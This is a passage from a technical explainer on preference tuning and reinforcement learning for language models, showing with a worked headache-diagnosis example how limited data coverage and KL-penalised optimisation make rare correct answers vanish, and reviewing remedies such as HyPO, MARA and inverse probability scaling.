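### How often a rare answer reaches a rater

Suppose a developer collects n comparisons for prompts like the one about morning headaches, and the model writes both answers in each pair independently. An answer of probability p then appears 2np times on average, and the chance that it never appears is

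$$(1-p)^{2n}$$

With p = 0.001 and n = 1,000, we should expect two appearances, with about a 14% chance of none.

| Probability of the answer | n = 100 | n = 1,000 | n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 4 expected, 2% chance of none | 40 expected, almost no chance of none | 400 expected, almost no chance of none |
| 0.001 | 0.2 expected, 82% | 2 expected, 14% | 20 expected, almost no chance of none |
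| 0.0001 | 0.02 expected, 98% | 0.2 expected, 82% | 2 expected, 14% |

Here n counts only comparisons for this kind of prompt. If one prompt in a thousand describes such a headache, a dataset of 100,000 comparisons has n = 100. The tumour answer, with a probability of 0.02, would appear about four times, and an answer with a probability of 0.001 would probably not appear at all. Ranking more answers per prompt helps, but the number of pairs grows faster than the number of answers. The InstructGPT contractors ranked up to nine answers at a time. Nine answers give 36 pairs but are only nine draws from the model, so they would include an answer with a probability of 0.001 about 0.9% of the time.

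Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, measured how often this happens with answers that reflect particular values. For everyday requests, they drew sets of four answers, usually the most that raters see, from each of 21 language models. On average, only 15% of the sets contained an answer reflecting traditional values, such as religious belief, and 30% contained one reflecting "survival" values, which emphasise economic and physical security. If every draw had the same probability of reflecting the values in question, that probability would be about 4% for traditional values and 8.5% for survival values. Sampling tokens more randomly did not reliably help. Asking a model to write four answers at once that represented diverse values raised the shares of sets to 60% and 53%.

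The candidates also affected what models could learn. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o pick the answer in each pair that better reflected a chosen value, then trained models on its choices. The same judge labelled every dataset and evaluated every trained model, so the datasets differed only in their candidate answers. Models trained on independently drawn candidates beat their original versions only about half the time, even when 21 different models had supplied the candidates. Models trained on candidates written together won about 70% to 90% of the time. The judge's choices were consistent, but too few of the independently drawn pairs contained answers that differed in how well they reflected the chosen value.

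### When raters see the answer and reject it

More comparisons will eventually include a rare answer, but this doesn't help if the raters fail to recognise that it is right. In the headache example, students prefer tension headache to a tumour 73% of the time. Suppose a tenth of the raters know better and always choose the tumour. It then wins 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.27, or about 34%, of these comparisons, and the Bradley-Terry model gives it a reward relative to tension headache of

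$$\ln\frac{0.34}{0.66}\approx-0.65$$

More comparisons from the same pool would not change this. The knowledgeable raters would have to make up about 32% of the pool before the reward model favoured it.

In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) compared crowd workers with screened experts using MultiPref, a dataset in which two crowd workers and two experts judged each of 10,461 pairs. On the 2,885 pairs where the raters within each group agreed, the two groups' labels differed 23.6% of the time, and they chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time. Over all pairs, the share of opposite winners ranges from 2.5% to 29.8%, depending on the tie-breaking rule. The two experts disagreed on half of all pairs, so some of the difference between the groups is probably noise rather than superior knowledge.

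A language model that replaces the crowd as judge may have the same blind spots. Jha tested three models as judges, and all agreed more often with the crowd than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. This may be because developers had trained these models on crowd preferences, but Jha did not test that explanation. A developer could easily miss the problem, because the six models in MultiPref rank in the same order under crowd and expert labels.

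### What it means for data to cover an answer

Researchers in reinforcement learning use *coverage conditions* to state how well a dataset must represent the policies that a learner might produce. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, applied two such conditions to preference tuning. They assume that the reference model writes the answers for comparison. If ρ is the distribution of prompts, *global coverage* requires, for every policy π,

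$$\max_{x,y:\rho(x)>0}\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\le C_{\text{glo}}$$

"Every policy" includes one that always gives the reference model's rarest answer, so C_glo must be at least 1 divided by that answer's probability. If we treat each diagnosis in the headache example as one answer, the rarest has probability 0.02 and C_glo is 50. Complete replies require a far larger C_glo, above 10³⁰ for a reply of 100 tokens that each have probability one half.

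*Local KL-ball coverage* applies the same limit only to policies near the reference model:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x))\big]\le\varepsilon_{\text{KL}}\;\Longrightarrow\;\max_{x,y:\rho(x)>0}\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\le C_{\varepsilon_{\text{KL}}}$$

For the headache prompt alone, the expert's KL divergence from the reference model is 0.31. A policy held to that limit can name a tumour with probability at most about 0.205, so the constant is about 10 instead of 50. But if the reference model also gave a fifth diagnosis with a probability of one in a million, the same limit would let a policy raise that probability to about 3.3%, a factor of 33,000. The local condition is weaker than the global one, but it can still be very hard to satisfy when some answers are rare.

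An even weaker condition requires the data to cover only the best policy. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) describes how theoretical work on learning from fixed datasets moved from requiring coverage of all policies to requiring coverage of one. In the headache example, only the coverage ratio of 10 between the expert and the reference model would matter. Song and colleagues cite an earlier proof that covering the best policy can be enough for a *pessimistic* learner, one that uses worst-case estimates for answers it has little data on. They consider the method computationally intractable for language models and conjecture that an ordinary KL penalty cannot replace it.

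### An answer that the comparisons leave free

Song and colleagues prove that DPO needs global coverage. Their counterexample has one prompt and three possible answers, and the reference model writes only y₁ and y₂, so no rater ever judges y₃. They assume in DPO's favour that the rewards implied by its policy have a mean squared error of at most ε on the reference model's answers. Let r* be the true reward, shifted so that the optimal probabilities are exactly π_ref e^{r*/β}. A policy can satisfy the assumption while underestimating both rewards by √ε:

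$$\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i)}=r^*(y_i)-\sqrt{\varepsilon},\qquad i=1,2$$

The probabilities of y₁ and y₂ then add up to less than 1, and the rest goes to the answer that nobody has judged:

$$\pi(y_3)=1-e^{-\sqrt{\varepsilon}/\beta}$$

With β = 0.1 and an error of just 0.01 reward points, the policy gives y₃ a probability of 9.5%. Since the reference model gives y₃ zero probability, the reverse KL is infinite, and the policy's score under the KL-penalised objective is minus infinity.

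The DPO loss does not prevent this because it depends only on the ratio of the preferred answer's probability to the rejected one's. Shrinking both by the same factor leaves the loss unchanged, so a policy that gave y₃ a probability of 99% would fit the comparisons equally well. An ordinary softmax would keep the KL finite. If the reference model gave y₃ a probability of 10⁻¹², the policy that gives it 9.5% would have a reverse KL of about 2.3 nats. But the comparisons would still provide almost no evidence about whether y₃ is nonsense or the neurologist's diagnosis.

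A neural network's answers share parameters, so training on some answers also affects others. Song and colleagues simulated this with 100 answers described by 16 shared features. They compared only 50 of them and left out the best one, but both DPO and online reinforcement learning still raised its probability. In a second simulation with no shared features, DPO raised the average probability of the answers left out of the comparisons, although it had no information about their quality.

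Generalisation could therefore help or hurt the tumour answer. A network might learn from other complaints that raters like replies that rule out a dangerous cause, and so favour a tumour answer that no one has judged. If the raters are students who dislike alarming replies, the network might instead extend that dislike to a diagnosis they have never seen.

### Why online training needs less coverage

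Online RLHF applies the KL penalty to new answers that it draws from the policy during training. Song and colleagues assume that the learned rewards lie between −R′ and R′, which developers can enforce by clipping them. The reference model then scores at least −R′ and pays no penalty, while no policy can earn an average reward above R′. The best policy must score at least as well as the reference model, so

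$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{RLHF}}\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\le\frac{2R'}{\beta}$$

This keeps the policy within the region where local coverage applies. The policy then falls short of the optimum by at most order C_{ε_KL}√ε, where ε_KL = 2R′/β and ε is now the reward model's mean squared error. The corresponding bound for DPO is C_glo√ε. In the three-answer example, online RLHF gives y₃ zero probability. But with R′ = 1 and β = 0.1, ε_KL is 20 nats, so the local constant can still be as large as the enormous factor in the bound by Huang and colleagues.

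The survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) attributes the difference to exploration, since online methods can generate good answers that the dataset lacks. The proof depends on bounded rewards and a penalty on the answers the model actually gives, not on exploration. The bounds and the penalty stop an unjudged answer from dominating the model's output, but they don't supply a missing one. If y₃ is the neurologist's diagnosis, the online policy never gives it.

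Song and colleagues used this argument to design Hybrid Preference Optimization (HyPO). It trains on the usual DPO pairs but also samples answers from the current model, which need no ratings, and penalises their reverse KL from the reference model. In a test on summarising Reddit posts, with GPT-4 as judge, a model with 2.8 billion parameters had a win rate of 50.5% with HyPO and 44.4% with DPO, and HyPO reduced the KL from 69 to 49. With Llama 3 8B, HyPO scored 30.7% and DPO 28.4% on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2.0 after correction for length.

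These scores come from small models released in 2023 and 2024, so they are now of historical interest. Even then, HyPO had a lower win rate on the summaries than PPO, the standard online method. Song and colleagues acknowledge that, because of this result, their theory may not explain all the benefits of online training.

### How a small average error can hide a bad policy

The bounds above multiply the reward model's average error by a coverage constant. If that constant is large, a reward model can be accurate on its training data and still lead to a bad policy. Lukas calls this *error-regret mismatch* in a LessWrong post about a 2025 ICML paper written with Leon Lang, Joar Skalse and others. *Regret* is the best achievable reward minus a policy's reward.

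Suppose a harmful reply has a probability of 0.1% under the reference model and should score one point below every other reply, but the reward model scores it one point above them. If all its other rewards are correct, the reward model's average error on the reference model's answers is only 0.002 points. It also ranks about 99.8% of pairs correctly, since few pairs include the harmful reply. But with β = 0.1, the KL-penalised optimum multiplies the odds of the harmful reply by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, which raises its probability from 0.1% to 96%.

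The opposite error can create a coverage gap. If an expert's answer starts with a probability of 0.001 and deserves one point more than the alternatives, but the reward model gives it one point less, the average error is again 0.002. The answer's probability should rise to 96% but instead falls to about one in 22 million. A developer who looked only at average error or accuracy could not tell this reward model from a good one. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) cites several experiments in which more accurate reward models did not necessarily produce better language models.

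Lukas and co-authors define a training distribution as *safe* if every reward model with a small enough average error on it leads to a policy with low regret. A small enough error guarantees low regret if the distribution gives every answer some probability. Without a KL penalty, however, the allowable error is proportional to the smallest probability in the distribution, which is tiny for language. They also prove that, for any fixed error, a distribution is unsafe if it gives too little probability to the answers of some bad policy. A similar result holds for RLHF with a KL penalty when every prompt has a bad answer that is rare enough.

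These are worst-case results. A distribution counts as unsafe if even one harmful reward model fits the data, however unlikely training is to find it. According to the post, deep learning often does better than the worst case, and it is an open question how many real failures have this cause.

### Sampling new comparisons from the current model

So far, the comparisons have stayed fixed even when the policy generated new answers. If the developer can also collect new judgements, each round can compare answers from the latest model. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) analyses a version of DPO that does this. A large enough first batch moves the policy closer to the target, so the policy more often generates answers that are likely under the target. This makes the next batch more informative, which moves the policy closer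 still.

To state the saving, let C be the largest coverage constant among policies within distance R of the target, where distance refers to the policies' parameters. C measures how much the features of the target's answers vary relative to those of the answers that the sampling policy writes. To reach a distance of ε from the target, the numbers of comparisons needed are roughly

$$n_{\text{offline}}\gtrsim\frac{C}{\varepsilon^2},\qquad n_{\text{on-policy}}\sim\max\left(\frac{R^2}{\varepsilon^2},\;C\ln\frac{R}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

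Ignoring constants, with C = 1,000, R = 7 and ε = 0.1, the offline learner needs 100,000 comparisons and the on-policy learner about 5,000. These sample bounds, unlike those in the previous section, include a lower bound for every method that uses only comparisons sampled from the starting policy.

The result assumes that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model and that the policies' log-probabilities differ from the starting model's by a weighted sum of known features. It also assumes that the target belongs to this family and that its answers vary in every direction the features describe. The first batch must also contain on the order of C comparisons, which is a problem for rare answers because C can be exponentially large in R. With on-policy sampling, later rounds need fewer comparisons, but the first does not.

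Kim and colleagues also assume that the feedback exactly follows the target's preferences, and note that the policy would otherwise converge to the preferences of whoever supplies the feedback. If students are the raters, each round could therefore cover the expert's answers less well than the last. For β = 0.1, the policy that best fits the students' rewards names a tumour about once in a million replies. A thousand comparisons would include about 40 tumour answers if they came from the reference model, but only 0.002 on average if they came from this policy.

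*When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) found that a poor judge can also undermine on-policy training in practice. Online DPO did substantially worse with a small language model as the judge than with a dedicated reward model. The paper suggests that the judge may need continual updating as the policy changes. According to another survey, *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), online preference tuning mostly reshapes what a model already does, because the model can learn only from answers it produces.

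Kim and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B with a reward model as the judge. Llama's length-corrected AlpacaEval score was 32.0% before training and 39.8%, 43.2% and 45.4% after successive on-policy rounds. Three passes over a fixed dataset gave 41.3%. This agrees with the theory, but a win rate measures the quality of typical answers, not whether rare ones became more likely.

### A gap that coverage does not fully explain

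Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, doubt that coverage fully explains why online methods do better. A reward model trained on the raters' comparisons contains no information beyond those comparisons, and sampling from the policy adds no human judgements. They prove that if the reward model and the policy can express the same reward functions, and optimisation is exact, online and offline training reach the same solution regardless of coverage. This is consistent with the earlier separation result, because that result assumes a bounded reward model for online RLHF but no such bound on the reward implied by a DPO policy.

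Swamy and colleagues still found a gap in practice when they trained summarisation models online and offline with the same loss, the same form of KL penalty and the same human comparisons. For the online version, they sampled 25 summaries per prompt, scored them with a reward model, and used the best and worst as a new training pair. The online version's win rate was 10 to 12 percentage points higher than the offline version's over a range of dataset sizes. Nearly tripling the number of prompts for online training made almost no difference.

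There could still be a coverage effect even though the runs used the same penalty, because the penalty inside DPO applies only to the answers in the training pairs. These answers came from various earlier models in the offline runs and from the model about to be trained in the online runs. When Swamy and colleagues built the offline dataset from the starting model's own summaries, one online round from that model performed about as well as offline DPO. But a further online round starting from the DPO model still improved that model, with no new human judgements.

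One hypothesis is that recognising a good summary is often easier than writing one. If so, the reward model can learn a fairly simple rule from limited data, and online training only has to find a policy that satisfies it. Offline DPO instead has to learn to write good summaries directly from the comparisons. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) later gave this hypothesis some support. It found that a separate preference model classified newly generated answers more accurately than a DPO policy's implied preferences did.

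To test this explanation, Swamy and colleagues looked for tasks where judging should be about as hard as writing. In one, the summaries were two words long, and online training improved the win rate by only about one percentage point. Coverage could also explain this small gain, since there are far fewer possible two-word summaries. In the other, the reward for a full-length summary was its word overlap with a human-written reference, so a judge would in effect have to know the reference text. Online training brought no improvement. Coverage can't easily explain this result, because the summaries were as long as before and again came from the model itself.

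If Swamy and colleagues are right, a reward model could learn to recognise a good diagnosis from fewer comparisons than a policy would need to learn to give it. It could then reward the tumour answer even if raters had seldom judged it, as long as it had learned the right rule from their other judgements. The reward would have an effect only if the policy produced that answer during training. Swamy and colleagues measured only average win rates on summaries, so their results do not show how often this happens with rare answers.

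## Why optimising a reward concentrates probability on few answers

The trained model would almost never name a tumour even if its developer collected comparisons covering every diagnosis, fitted the raters' rewards perfectly and optimised without error. This follows from the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective.

### The policy that maximises the objective

Written in full for a single prompt, the best policy is

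$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Z only makes the probabilities sum to 1. To prove that π* is the best policy, write the reward as β log e^{r/β} and combine it with the logarithms in the KL penalty:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})=-\beta\sum_y\pi(y\mid x)\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi^*)$$

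The first term on the right does not depend on π. The KL divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* maximises the objective.

In the headache example with β = 1, we multiply the probabilities of tension headache and migraine by e (about 2.72), that of medication overuse by 1.65, and that of a tumour by 1. The products add up to 2.60, and dividing by this total lowers the probability of a tumour from 0.02 to about 0.008.

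| Policy | Tension headache | Migraine | Medication overuse | Tumour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Optimum, β = 10 | 0.604 | 0.302 | 0.077 | 0.018 |
| Optimum, β = 1 | 0.628 | 0.314 | 0.051 | 0.008 |
| Optimum, β = 0.1 | 0.666 | 0.333 | 0.0006 | 0.000001 |
| Expert | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes from the same formula that the KL penalty prevents mode collapse, because no answer's probability falls to zero. The probabilities do stay above zero, but at β = 0.1 it would take about three million samples to have a 95% chance of seeing the tumour answer once.

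### Small reward differences become large probability differences

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, examined what this optimum implies for diversity. They treat reinforcement learning as an attempt to match a target distribution, π*, which the reward, the reference model and β fix before training begins. Their main tool is the ratio between two answers, in which Z cancels:

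$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_2\mid x)}=\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}+\frac{r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)}{\beta}$$

The ratio between two answers' probabilities therefore grows exponentially with the difference in their rewards. The reference model names tension headache 30 times as often as a tumour. The students' one-point preference raises this ratio to 82 at β = 1 and to about 660,000 at β = 0.1. In the same way, a modest majority preference among raters can lead the model to give the majority's answer almost every time.

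When the penalty is weak, even tiny differences in reward produce large differences in probability. GX-Chen and colleagues describe β = 0.001 as common, and at that value a reward advantage of 0.1 makes an answer about 10⁴³ times as likely as an alternative that was equally likely before training. Learned reward models rarely give two answers exactly the same score, so one usually becomes much more likely than the other. If the students' reward model gave migraine 0.95 instead of 1, the optimal policy at β = 0.01 would name tension headache about 300 times as often as migraine, instead of twice as often.

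The same thing happens among different wordings of one diagnosis. Suppose one migraine reply in a thousand uses a phrasing that scores 0.1 points higher than the rest. At β = 0.01, that phrasing would make up 96% of the optimal policy's migraine replies.

Developers sometimes add an entropy bonus, which rewards a policy for spreading out its probability. With a bonus of weight η, the optimum becomes proportional to

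$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\beta/(\beta+\eta)}\,e^{r(x,y)/(\beta+\eta)}$$

The bonus flattens the reference distribution and weakens the reward's effect, but an answer's probability still depends exponentially on its reward. With β and η both at 0.1, the tumour answer has a probability of about 0.0007. This is far higher than one in a million, but the bonus also raises the probability of every other low-scoring answer, including nonsense.

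### Equal rewards preserve the starting imbalance

If two answers earn the same reward, the last term of the ratio formula is zero, and their probabilities keep the ratio they had in the reference model. For example, migraine is half as likely as tension headache in every row of the table except the expert's. This case matters for RLVR, where a checker usually gives every correct answer the same reward.

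Suppose an expert corrected the students' scores so that a tumour earned 1 point, like tension headache and migraine. At β = 0.1, the tumour's probability would rise only from 0.020 to 0.022, and a smaller β could not raise it above 0.02/0.92, which is also about 0.022. The correct answers can gain only the 0.08 that medication overuse had, and they share it in proportion to their existing probabilities. On a problem that the reference model solves 1% of the time, a rare correct answer could become up to 100 times as likely, but the probability of every other correct answer would rise by the same factor.

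The tumour answer would need a reward 3.4β higher to become as likely as tension headache, since 3.4 is the natural logarithm of 30. At β = 0.1 this is 0.34 points. A weak penalty therefore makes a rare answer more likely if its reward is higher than the common answer's, and less likely if its reward is lower. GX-Chen and colleagues tested this in a simulation with 100 possible answers. One group of good answers had a reward of 0.75, and another had a reward of 1 but was less likely under the reference model. The formula predicted that the optimum would switch to the second group when β fell below about 0.13. The trained policy switched when β was lowered from 0.15 to 0.10.

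The paper's title slightly overstates its result. When correct answers have equal rewards, the objective preserves the reference model's balance among them, so the optimum is concentrated on one answer only if the reference model already strongly favoured it over the other correct ones.

### Why a forward KL penalty is not enough

Statisticians often describe the reverse KL as mode-seeking and the forward KL as mass-covering. If we fit a single bell curve to a distribution with two peaks, minimising the reverse KL puts the curve on one peak, while minimising the forward KL stretches it over both. GX-Chen and colleagues point out that this contrast depends on the bell curve being unable to fit both peaks. A flexible model can match the whole distribution under either measure, so the choice of target distribution matters more than the choice of measure.

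Replacing the penalty in the objective with the forward KL from the reference model changes the optimum to

$$\pi_{\text{fwd}}(y\mid x)=\frac{\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}{\Lambda-r(x,y)}$$

where Λ is a number above the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities sum to 1. (The formula assumes that the reference model can already give a highest-reward answer.) Answers with equal rewards again keep their reference ratio, and as β shrinks the probability again concentrates on the highest rewards. GX-Chen and colleagues also prove that the gradient of this objective is not, in general, that of a forward KL divergence to any fixed target. The mass-covering intuition therefore does not carry over.

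The choice of penalty still makes a large difference to answers with low rewards. For the headache prompt at β = 0.1, the forward penalty gives a Λ of about 1.09 and a probability of 0.0018 for the tumour answer, about 1,800 times as high as with the reverse penalty. The forward optimum divides by the gap in reward instead of exponentiating it, so low-scoring answers lose probability much more slowly as the gap grows. This lends some support to *The Choice of Divergence* (2026), which argues that researchers have neglected alternatives to the reverse KL as a way to preserve diversity. But even with the forward penalty, the tumour answer keeps less than a tenth of its starting probability.

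Another proposal keeps the target π* and changes how training approaches it. In *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2026) blame the loss of diversity on the reverse KL to the target, which leads a model to concentrate on some of the target's high-probability regions and neglect others. Minimising the forward KL to π* would avoid this, but it requires samples from π*, which nobody has. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) therefore uses an approximation, training the policy to divide its probability within each group of sampled answers according to their rewards. Such methods could help a model that fails to reach π*, but they can't help with the tumour answer under the students' rewards, because a model that matched π* perfectly at β = 0.1 would name a tumour once in a million replies.

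### Changing the rewards to change the target

GX-Chen and colleagues instead change the rewards so that the optimum gives all good answers the same probability. They call the method Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation, or MARA. In each batch of sampled answers, the developer first picks a threshold τ above which an answer counts as good. If the reward has no natural cut-off, τ can be a high percentile of the batch's rewards. The good answer with the highest probability under the reference model becomes the anchor, z. Every good answer y then receives a new reward,

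$$\bar r(y)=r(z)+\beta\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

and answers below the threshold keep their old one. The added term exactly offsets the lower reference probability. When we put the new reward into the formula for the optimum, every good answer gets a weight of π_ref(z)e^{r(z)/β}, whatever its own starting probability.

If the expert's correction gives the tumour a reward of 1 and τ is also 1, tension headache becomes the anchor. At β = 0.1, the tumour's reward rises to 1 + 0.1 ln 30, or 1.34, and migraine's rises to 1.07. The optimum then gives each of the three diagnoses a probability of about one third.

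In the clearest experiment, Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, had to pick 1 or 2 at random and was rewarded for either number if the format was correct. With ordinary KL-penalised training at several values of β, all but one run ended with the model giving only one number, usually 1, which it already gave more often before training. With MARA, the model gave the two numbers about equally often in many runs and still learned the format.

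On open-ended tasks the gains were smaller. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on chat prompts with a learned reward model, then had it answer each test prompt ten times. Before training, the model gave an average of 4.0 meaningfully distinct answers per prompt. The average was 3.9 after training with RLOO (a standard policy-gradient method), 4.1 with MARA and a reverse penalty, and 4.6 with MARA and a forward penalty. The standard errors were about 0.25, so only the last gain is notable. A separate reward model also scored MARA's answers higher. However, when diversity was measured by how similar the answers were in meaning, it stayed below the untrained model's level.

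A third test applied MARA to a model that proposes drug molecules. Within 10,000 reward evaluations, MARA found 6,834 distinct high-scoring molecules on one task, while the established method REINVENT found 6,569. On a harder task, MARA found 5,635 and REINVENT found 5,433, but with a different setting of REINVENT's reward scale, MARA found 5,353 and REINVENT found 5,544.

MARA also gives equal probability to each reply that passes the threshold, not to each diagnosis. If a thousand wordings of a tension-headache reply pass and ten wordings of a tumour reply do, the optimal model gives the tension-headache diagnosis a hundred times as often as the tumour diagnosis. Even when the diagnoses are equally likely, MARA does not reproduce the expert's proportions.

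### How equally good answers drift apart during training

The optimum alone doesn't easily explain the runs that picked 1 or 2. At the optimum, the less likely of two equally rewarded answers never becomes the most likely answer, yet a few runs seem to have settled on 2. Something during training must also push the model towards a single answer.

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, trace this to the practice of maximising average reward. They analyse a softmax policy that chooses directly among a few outcomes and follows the exact gradient, with no sampling noise. If p_i is the probability of outcome i and a_i is its *advantage*, meaning its reward minus the policy's current average reward, then

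$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j}=p_i a_i-p_j a_j$$

Training multiplies each outcome's update by its current probability, so if two outcomes have the same positive advantage, the more likely one gains probability faster. This makes its next update larger still.

For example, suppose tension headache and migraine each earn 1 point, all other diagnoses count as one wrong answer that earns 0, and there is no KL penalty. The model starts with 90% of its answers correct and names tension headache twice as often as migraine. Solving the equations shows that, although both diagnoses earn the same reward, the ratio grows to about 4 to 1 by the time 99% of answers are correct, and to about 10 to 1 at 99.9%.

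Sinha and colleagues go too far in arguing that the ratio between outcomes grows exponentially and that collapse is inevitable even with a KL penalty. In this example, the advantage of a correct answer equals the probability of a wrong one, so it shrinks as the model improves, and going from 99% to 99.9% takes more than eight times as long as going from 90% to 99%. With a KL penalty of any strength, exact optimisation in the same simple model would end at π*, where the ratio is again 2 to 1.

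In practice, however, training estimates the gradient from a few samples, which makes the drift worse. The usual algorithm for RLVR, *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), samples a group of answers to each prompt and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, show that chance differences within these groups are enough to start the drift. In their simulations, even when all correct answers began equally likely, GRPO amplified whichever one happened to appear more often. An answer whose probability is well below one divided by the group size usually does not appear in the group, so it gets no reinforcement while others become more likely.

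Li, Galhotra and Cardie (2026), in *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay*, measured how often a correct approach recovers after becoming rare. They simulated a policy choosing among 300 responses, including two sets that represented different correct approaches with equal rewards. Across 900 runs with group sizes of 8 to 32 and a KL penalty of 0.01 or 0.05, one approach became rare enough in 92.4% of runs that it was expected to appear less than once per group. In only 2.6% of those runs did it rise back above that level within the next 200 updates. The KL penalty should in theory have restored the balance, but it acts through the same samples, which hardly ever included the rare approach.

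Language models show a similar pattern. In *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026) built problems with several correct solutions and wrote programs to tell the solutions apart. After reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), Qwen2.5-3B's correct answers were less varied in 14 of 15 comparisons. Before training, the model solved 73 of 128 Python problems in more than one way, and after one of the training methods this fell to as few as 22. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, a stronger model, coloured graphs correctly in all 1,024 attempts at 128 problems, but its eight attempts at each problem produced only 1.16 different colourings on average. Without an earlier version of that model for comparison, we can't tell how much of this repetition came from reinforcement learning.

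### Dividing the reward by an answer's frequency

Sinha and colleagues propose to cancel the factor that causes the drift. Their *inverse probability scaling* divides an outcome's reward by its current probability, which the gradient treats as a constant. The score z_i that the softmax turns into p_i then changes according to

$$\frac{dz_i}{dt}=r_i-p_i\sum_k r_k$$

This is zero when p_i equals r_i divided by the sum of all rewards. If the rewards are non-negative and not all zero, the probabilities converge to these values, so outcomes with equal rewards end up equally likely, whatever their initial probabilities.

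In practice, the developer estimates each outcome's probability from the sampled answers. If one correct outcome appears 12 times among 16 answers and another appears once, the developer multiplies the reward by 16/12 for each of the 12 and by 16 for the single one, which gives both outcomes the same total weight. A lower limit on the estimated probability prevents extreme multipliers.

The effect was large for Gemma-3 4B, a small Google model. Sinha and colleagues used test problems with a known, finite set of valid solutions and measured what share of those solutions the trained model could find.

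| Task | GRPO | GRPO with inverse probability scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs that fit the data | 16% | 44% |
| 3D structures that fit a view from above | 32% | 90% |
| Logical formulas that fit the observations | 10% | 61% |

These problems were small (the graphs had four nodes, for example), and a program could recognise when two answers were equivalent. For medical advice, someone would first have to decide which replies count as the same diagnosis. Sinha and colleagues also note that the method does not directly apply to algorithms such as PPO with a learned critic, which rely on value estimates instead of outcome frequencies.

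Inverse probability scaling also depends on the reward's zero point. Adding five points to every reward changes neither π* nor the raters' predicted choices, but it raises the tumour's share under inverse probability scaling from zero (with the students' rewards of 1, 1, 0.5 and 0) to 22% (with 6, 6, 5.5 and 5). The method therefore suits a checker, which gives wrong answers a zero, better than a reward model trained on comparisons, whose zero point is arbitrary.

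### Telling the two causes apart

GX-Chen and colleagues explain what happens when training achieves its stated objective, while Sinha and colleagues explain how training can favour one answer even when the objective doesn't. A developer can tell which is happening by comparing the probabilities of equally rewarded answers before and after training. If the ratio between them is unchanged, the imbalance came from the reference model, but if it has grown, the learning process added to it. Sampling larger groups should reduce the imbalance added by learning, as it did in simulations by Li and colleagues, but would not reduce the imbalance inherited from the reference model.

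For the patient with headaches, the reward's optimum matters more than the drift among equally good answers. The students give the tumour a lower reward than the other diagnoses, so even a perfect learning process would make it rarer. Drift becomes important once a better reward gives the tumour a high score while it is still an uncommon answer.

### What the remedies need from the reward and the samples

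The table below shows the tumour's probability at each method's optimum when each diagnosis is treated as a single answer. The first column uses the students' rewards, and the second uses the expert's correction, which gives the tumour 1 point. All figures use β = 0.1 except those for inverse probability scaling, which are calculated without a KL penalty.

| Method | Students' rewards | Tumour also earns 1 |
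|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL penalty | 0.000001 | 0.022 |
| Forward KL penalty | 0.0018 | 0.021 |
| MARA, τ = 1 | 0.0000008 | 0.33 |
| Inverse probability scaling | 0 | 0.29 |

With the students' rewards, both remedies widen the gap slightly. MARA spreads probability evenly over the answers the students like, and inverse probability scaling assigns zero probability to any answer that receives no reward. Once the tumour answer receives a reward, both remedies raise its probability well above its starting value and above the expert's 0.20.

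The answer must also appear in the samples, because neither method can adjust the reward of a reply the model has not written. A group of 16 samples from the reference model has a 28% chance of including a tumour answer. If each sample had only a one in ten thousand chance of giving that answer, about one group in 625 would include it.

Storing good answers when they appear can reduce this dependence. d'Aliberti and colleagues keep one verified example of each solution found during training and continue training on all of them equally, which improved both accuracy and variety. Li and colleagues fill their store before training with varied correct answers chosen from 128 samples per problem, and reuse an answer only when the model has become less likely to give it. At the reference model's rate of 0.02, 128 samples would usually include a tumour answer, but at a rate of one in ten thousand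 they almost never would. In both methods a checker decides what enters the store, so a checker that judged answers as the students do would leave the tumour out.

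## What the KL penalty to the reference model protects

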